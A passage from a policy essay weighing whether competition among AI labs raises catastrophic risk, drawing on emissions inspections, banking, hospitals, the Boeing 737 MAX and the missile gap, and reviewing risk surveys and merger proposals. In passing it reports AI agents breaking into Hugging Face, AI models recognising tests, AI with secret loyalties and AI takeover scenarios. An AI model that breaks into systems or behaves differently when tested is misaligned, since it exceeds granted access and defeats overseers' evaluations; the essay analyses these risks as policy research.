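Chilean stations also became more lenient in their tests of brakes and other safety equipment, but traffic accidents did not increase. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers still learn about a fault even when the station passes the car, and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have a strong reason to fix their own brakes, but their exhaust mostly harms other people.

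These garages resemble AI auditors more than AI labs. If labs can choose among competing evaluators, an evaluator that delays a release may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Bennett and colleagues cite similar evidence from finance, where ratings became more generous after a third bond-rating agency entered the market. The White House accord requires an external auditor but doesn't specify who chooses it. Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market to a single inspector, or assigning drivers to stations. A government could likewise assign evaluators to labs.

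An agreement among rivals to compete less can hold back safety as well as protect it. In 2021, for example, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum.

### Why the evidence on banks conflicts

Economists have two opposing theories about how competition affects risky lending. In one, a bank with few rivals lends cautiously because it would lose years of large expected profits if it failed. Competition reduces those profits, so the bank has less reason to be careful. In the other, competition forces banks to charge lower interest. Borrowers who owe less interest have less need to take on risky projects, so fewer default and banks become safer.

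One of the cleanest tests of the effects of competition comes from nineteenth-century American banking. Founding a national bank in a town of more than 6,000 people required twice as much capital as in a smaller town. The rule applied only to new banks, so when a census showed that a town had passed 6,000, its existing banks gained protection from newcomers without having to raise more capital themselves. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2018) compared towns just above the threshold with towns just below it.

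Over the next ten years, the existing banks in the protected towns increased their lending by 13 to 15 percentage points less than banks in the other towns, and their failure rate was about 5 points lower. The size of the difference in failure rates is doubtful, since only 4% of all the banks failed, but its direction supports the theory that profits make banks careful. A replication, *A comment on "Effects of Banking Competition"* (2024), found the results mostly stable, though sometimes sensitive to which towns and control variables it included.

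Banks behaved differently even in towns where the number of banks stayed the same, so the threat of a new competitor was enough to affect them. If AI labs respond the same way, counting the current labs will understate the competitive pressure on them, because followers are only months behind. The towns open to new banks also gained something from the extra risk, since their farms and factories grew faster.

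Other studies reached different conclusions. Carlson and colleagues cite research that found American banks became safer after states let them open branches more freely, and other research that found the same reforms led banks to take more risk. Because branching also let banks spread their loans over more places, the effect of competition is hard to isolate. In the 1930s, some banks that faced a large new competitor became more efficient and were more likely to survive. Economists who pooled dozens of studies found an average effect of competition close to zero, but real effects in opposite directions could be canceling out.

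AI labs fit the first theory better than the second. A lab that expects to earn high profits for many years has more to lose from a disaster, and competition could reduce those profits. The second theory depends on the interest that borrowers pay, and AI has no obvious equivalent. But even a very profitable lab would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe.

### Hospitals that competed on quality

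In January 2006, England's National Health Service began giving every patient a choice of hospital for planned treatment. Before that, most patients went to their local hospital. The government paid a fixed price for each procedure, so a hospital could earn more only by attracting more patients, and it couldn't attract them by charging less.

*Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) compared places where patients had several hospitals within reach with places where they had little choice. It measured quality by the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days. These patients need emergency care and rarely choose their hospital, so a hospital can't improve its figures by attracting healthier ones. If competition for planned operations led to better management, emergency care should have improved too.

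Before the reform, heart-attack death rates followed similar trends in areas with more and less competition. Afterwards, they fell faster where there was more competition, by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of competition. Over two years, this would prevent about six deaths per 1,000 heart-attack patients, compared with an average of 138 deaths per 1,000 over the whole period. The results held up in tests designed to separate competition from the effects of being in a city, where a new treatment might arrive first and produce the same pattern.

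Competition between English hospitals had the opposite effect in the 1990s, when they competed for contracts on price as well as quality. Heart-attack deaths were higher where there was more competition. The hospitals may have moved money from emergency care to shortening waiting lists because buyers could see waiting times more easily than the quality of emergency care. Research on American hospitals with fixed prices mostly finds that competition saves lives, but one study of California found more deaths, possibly because the fixed price was too low to cover good care.

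Family doctors may be part of the reason the 2006 reform worked. A patient usually has a particular operation only once, but a doctor refers many patients and hears how they get on. Managers also had a personal stake, because the government rewarded good hospitals with more independence and sometimes removed the managers of bad ones.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul jet with engines that burned much less fuel. American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets the following July. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but within weeks it chose the faster option of putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, and called the result the 737 MAX.

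The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, and the pilots' manual didn't mention the software. Boeing wanted pilots to be able to switch to the new model without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed that training. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

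The US House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that financial pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and try to keep the 737 MAX programme on schedule. It also blamed poor engineering assumptions, concealment, and a system in which Boeing employees did much of the regulator's checking. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the regulator about the plane's flight-control software. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* treats the case as a clear precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure.

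The 737 MAX illustrates well how rivalry can lead to haste, but one case can't show how often that happens. Boeing and Airbus had competed fiercely for decades while flying became much safer, in an industry where regulators could ground a fleet and investigators published the cause of each crash. Even this system responded slowly. After the first MAX crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

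### The missile gap

In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, American intelligence agencies estimated that it could have 500 long-range nuclear missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting about mass production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing the "missile gap". By September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

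The US Air Force kept armed bombers in the air partly because it feared that a surprise Soviet missile attack would destroy them on the ground, but most of the missiles it feared didn't exist. The United States accepted a real risk of nuclear accident by flying them. In January 1961, one of these bombers broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons-safety engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding, though other experts dispute how close it came.

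Better information corrected the estimate but didn't end the build-up. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, because by then the programme had political and military support that no longer depended on the original fear. AI labs could also overestimate their rivals, since they can't see one another's internal models and a lab that wants investors has a reason to exaggerate its progress, as Khrushchev did. Embedded evaluators could correct these estimates, as spy satellites did, but they will probably need to be in place before the labs commit to racing.

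### What makes the difference

| Case | Who bears most of the harm | Can buyers judge quality? | Can a regulator inspect? | Can people recover and learn? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protein structures | Later researchers | Yes, from public scores | No regulator | Yes, by repeating the work |
| Emissions tests | The public | Yes, but many want a lenient test | Yes, but cheating is hard to catch | Partly |
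| American banks, 1867–1904 | Owners and depositors | Poorly | Yes | Yes, when one bank fails at a time |
| English hospitals after 2006 | Patients | Partly, with a doctor's help | Yes | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Passengers and crew | Not before a crash | Yes, but it relied on Boeing's staff | Yes, after many deaths |
| Missile gap | Everyone | No buyers | No | From accidents, but perhaps not from a war |
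| AI catastrophe | Everyone | No | Only in part | Perhaps not |

Competition is most likely to increase care when the people choosing a supplier would suffer from its mistakes and can foresee them. This is nearly true of AI's everyday reliability, which business customers can judge from many cases, as English family doctors can. Misuse is closer to the example of emissions tests. A customer whose harmless biology question triggers a safety filter would prefer a model without one, just as a driver with an old car prefers a lenient garage, and strangers bear most of the added risk.

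Making quality visible doesn't stop people from rushing if the reward goes to whoever finishes first. Scientists rushed their work on protein structures even though anyone can look up a structure's quality scores. AI labs also gain a lot from being first, so publishing safety scores may do little unless customers or governments act on them.

Fixed prices helped in the hospitals because they made hospitals compete mainly on quality, but they made New York's garages compete mainly on leniency. AI labs compete on price as well as on features that customers notice. In that respect they are more like the English hospitals of the 1990s, which may have neglected whatever their buyers couldn't see.

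Inspection is less effective when the firm can influence the test. New York audited every garage in 2010 and suspended or revoked the licences of 175. Yet Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed straight away. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official tests and cut emissions only during them. AI models increasingly recognise tests too, though nobody designed them to, so people inspecting AI models may face this problem even at an honest lab.

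The biggest difference between AI and these other industries is whether people can recover from the worst failures. Biologists can solve a protein's structure again, depositors can move to another bank, and regulators can ground an aircraft. AI labs have also learned from smaller incidents, as OpenAI did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But even with aviation's long experience of investigating crashes, regulators grounded the 737 MAX only after a second one. A permanent loss of human control over AI would leave no chance to correct the mistake.

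## Surveys, forecasts and comparisons with one lab or many

No earlier industry provides a historical rate of permanent catastrophe, so estimates of the risk from AI rely on people's judgement. These estimates range from well under 1% to about 50%, and one widely used hypothetical example goes up to 75%. Hardly any of the questions people were asked mention competition.

### What people have estimated

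In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One group was asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and gave a median answer of 5%. Another group was asked for the chance that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and gave a median of 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so the second median should have been lower. Many respondents probably had no settled figure in mind and let the wording influence their answers.

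Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records on ordinary questions about world events) made forecasts and debated them in four stages from June to October. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of debate did little to close the gap. The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and the two groups' forecasts were still far apart at the end.

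Prominent individuals often give higher numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*. Nanda spoke in a video series that a safety nonprofit collected from worried researchers, so the series doesn't show what a typical lab employee thinks.

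Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training models on human preferences and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, is one of the few people to tie a figure to the pace of development. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

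### A risk budget for three companies

Gan's model of racing labs uses a 75% figure from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). The figure is not a forecast, because they chose the numbers "for the sake of example", to show how a government could cap risk directly.

In their scheme, independent assessors get an employee's level of access to each company. They estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period will lead to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government forbids any company to exceed a set level of risk. The imaginary assessors conclude that going from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything would take 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk of takeover. The cap lowers the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

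Lifland and colleagues translate this into an average of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months, the total would be

1 − (1 − 0.01)^(3 × 18) = 42%

By the same formula, a total risk of 75% corresponds to about 2.5% a month per company. But the cap would slow the companies down and so lengthen the dangerous period. If that period lasted 30 months, each company would have to average under 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. Lifland and colleagues call even the 1% limit enormously high. Per hour, a risk of 1% a month is about 14,000 times the limit in American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

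Three labs compete in both versions of the example, so the drop from 75% to 40% is a guess about the effect of a common rule, not the effect of having fewer labs.

It also assumes that the assessors can do their job. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the same group's blog, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. In Westover's view, assessors would fall back on disputed judgement calls, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and companies might go on with dangerous work with official approval. Westover is criticising a rule that blocks unsafe deployments, which is narrower than a cap on everything a company does, but assessors who can't judge one model are unlikely to do better with a whole company.

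### Why nobody should average these figures

| Who | Event | Period | Conditions | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, Grace's survey | Extinction or similar loss of power | None given | None | 5% |
| Other respondents, same survey | The same, through failure to control AI | None given | None | 10% |
| Tournament superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Tournament AI experts | Extinction | By 2100 | None | 3% |
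| Hinton | End of humanity | Thirty years | None | 10–20% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None given | AI built as fast and easily as possible | About 50% |
| Lifland and colleagues, example | Irreversible AI takeover | 18-month takeoff | Three companies at full speed | 75% |
| Lifland and colleagues, example | Irreversible AI takeover | Slower takeoff | Three companies under a risk cap | About 40% |

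An AI takeover might not kill everyone, so one person can consistently give a much higher probability for takeover than for extinction. The conditions a question assumes matter even more. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that labs will build AI as fast as they can, with a 50% risk of catastrophe if they do and 5% if they don't. The overall risk is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%. With the same beliefs, that forecaster could answer "50%" to a survey that assumes labs build as fast as they can and "14%" to one that asks about the overall risk.

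An overall figure like 14% already includes a guess about how the industry will develop, so it can't show how much competition adds to the risk. To measure that, a survey would have to ask the same people to estimate the risk with one lab and with four, which neither Grace's survey nor the tournament did. Even then, the answers might not isolate the effect of competition. Someone asked to imagine a single lab will probably imagine a government frightened enough to merge the labs, and such a government might reduce the risk however many labs there were.

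The closest thing to a poll on competition is the employees' statement of July 2026, which describes intense pressure on every company not to slow down alone, but its signatories were self-selected. In the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 and drawing on a much broader group of experts, Bengio and colleagues judge that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. They don't estimate how much danger this adds, and they find only limited evidence on how well safeguards work in practice. They also describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in useless rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait for proof.

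### How much the judgement is worth

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think governments should ignore the probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact largely from physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters of extinction by AI have neither comparable past events nor a reliable theory, so their numbers make vague fears look like measurements. The objection is specific to this kind of forecast, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on another of its expert panels and values that work.

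Defenders of the numbers can answer that governments have to act on some view of the risk, and that ignoring a danger because it can't be measured amounts to setting its probability near zero. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't justify basing a policy on the difference between 5% and 10%.

Nobody can check who is right by scoring these forecasts, either. If one forecaster gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 50%, reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would favour the first by only 0.95 to 0.5, or less than two to one. Shorter-term forecasts are easier to score, and the tournament's were poor. The institute later found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems did so in July 2025. This counts only slightly against relying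 on the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because the institute found no clear link between people's short-term accuracy and their views on extinction.

There are also fewer independent opinions than estimates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who most fear AI takeover as a small, closely connected group. Two of the most quoted, Christiano and Ajeya Cotra of METR, are married to each other. The 75% figures for three racing labs from Gan's model and the AI Futures Project are the same estimate and should not be counted twice.

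Rivalry makes the shortage of evidence worse. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, estimated that its progress had roughly doubled in speed, and attributed most of the change to AI. Anthropic redacted the most important data, partly because the data could help competitors speed up their research. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the finding on trust, and METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to get access.

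Most people with inside knowledge also have something to gain or lose. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that some readers treat the developers' alarm as proof of danger, while others suspect that the developers want to slow ruinous capital spending. Neither inference is reliable. LeCun, who dismisses the danger, also has a company to promote.

### One Western project

Merging the labs is the most direct remedy if competition between them is the problem. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines this option. A merged project would have no Western rival. It could pool the labs' chips, which might lengthen the lead over China and leave more time to pause once systems became dangerous. Based on past trends reported by ChinaTalk, merging three equal labs would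 add about five months to that lead. The project would gain those months by reaching dangerous systems sooner, so it would be safer only if it then used the extra time to take precautions.

Forethought doubts that merging US labs into a single government project would reduce racing. China might merge its own labs in response, and teams inside a single project can race one another. A government that had presented the project to voters as a way to beat China would also find it hard to pause, however long its lead. Official interest in such a project has so far focused on winning the race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI.

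The security argument for a merger is stronger. RAND has found that, without government help, private companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would also be the most valuable target in the world, and the government could give three or four companies the same protection. Forethought concludes that merging would protect models better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to keep trying and would have more reason to.

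### Concentrated power and a single point of failure

Forethought tentatively concludes that merging the labs into a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Competing labs have to sell good systems to stay in business, which spreads the technology, whereas a single project could keep its best models to itself. It would also work more closely with the president than any one of several labs could. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition in an AI to serve a particular person. A small group might use such an AI to seize power permanently.

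Supporters of a merger can propose safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and resell the merged project's models, or banning the project from political lobbying. Forethought considers these weaker than competition, because a government can reverse a policy much more easily than a company can ignore its rivals.

A better answer is that power may concentrate even if the labs stay separate. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI improves itself fast enough. In that case, keeping the labs separate would mean that a private company held this power, with less public control than a national project would have. This answer holds only if one lab pulls far ahead of the others, which no lab has done since GPT-4.

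How much weight to give each risk depends partly on values. Suppose a merger cut the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 15% but raised the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 8%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would oppose the merger, because the total risk rises from 22% to 23%. If they thought the dictatorship was half as bad as a takeover, they would support it, because the weighted total falls from 21% to 19%. Formal models can't settle this, since they give conflicting results about consolidation and mostly leave out concentrated power.

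A single project also has no rival to find the faults its own tests miss. Models from different labs can have different faults. For example, GPT-5.5 judged refusals correctly in a test where Claude models mostly didn't. The usual reply is that four labs have four chances to cause a disaster, which matters most if sound systems couldn't contain a faulty one.

Forethought's conclusion also depends on its belief that governments could regulate several competing labs fairly well. This was easier to believe in 2024, before the White House accord, which is unenforceable. But the government that settled for the accord would also run a merged American project, so its reluctance to slow AI down counts against that option too.

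### An international project

Sharing control among countries is meant to address the fear of dictatorship. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation of the 1960s. The founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more existing labs to build the systems.

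The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or whether to release a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, the United States would have to persuade at least five others. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, in case the United States tried to take over.

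MacAskill tentatively prefers this to private labs under regulation, mainly because a monopoly could slow down at the critical time. The drawbacks he lists are more bureaucracy, less innovation and, even with these checks, more concentrated power. He would also have the project fund training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen, accepting earlier AGI in exchange for more control over it, which is dangerous if that control fails. China could join, but not as a founder, and if it stayed out, the race between countries would continue.

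### Keeping several labs

Other proposals leave the labs separate and try to change what they compete for. Besides the risk cap, Lifland and colleagues suggest that the US government could make each company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish the safety work, including most of the code, so a lab that disguised capability research as safety research would pay the full cost and share the results with its competitors. The percentages would be the same for every company, so a government would also find it harder to use them against a company it disliked than to use a disputed risk estimate.

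Some people would keep several labs because competition can spread good practice. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the policy. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's efforts to stay in front also push others to race to superintelligence, and that a lab can set an example from second place. He is persuasive that a lab doesn't need to lead, but one far behind would probably attract fewer of the recruits Amodei's method depends on.

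None of these writers argues for thirty frontier labs, but an efficient new training method could produce them. Power would be more widely spread, but oversight would be much harder. METR's study of Anthropic took four people 11 weeks, or 44 person-weeks. Repeating it at thirty labs would take 1,320 person-weeks, more than 25 years for one person, and the models would be out of date long before a small team finished. A cap on total risk would also be harder to enforce. To keep the total at 40% over 18 months, each of the thirty labs would have to stay near 0.1% a month, and no assessor could reliably tell that from 0.2%.

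### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute an assumption behind all these plans, that what happens inside the labs largely determines the danger. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They criticise both the industry and many of its fiercest opponents for treating capability as nearly all that matters.

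If Kapoor and colleagues are right, it matters less whether one lab or four reach a given capability, or whether they reach it in March or September. Governments would gain more from resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence. Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. A single national project would be such a measure.

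The argument that obstacles will slow AI's effects works better for its benefits than for its dangers. A hospital must wait for a regulator before it uses a new drug, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without waiting for approval. Criminals do face some obstacles, since growing a pathogen takes equipment and skill that a chatbot can't supply. Defenders can add more, but they need time, and competition affects how much time they have. If followers release open-weight models three to ten months after the leaders, defenders have about that long to prepare for attackers who can remove every safeguard from those models.

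Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which could overwhelm slow institutions. They doubt this will happen soon, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. METR's study of Anthropic relied on well-specified tests, on which Kapoor and colleagues would expect AI to perform best. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials with newer models, and their case would be seriously weakened if several of the new papers passed expert review.
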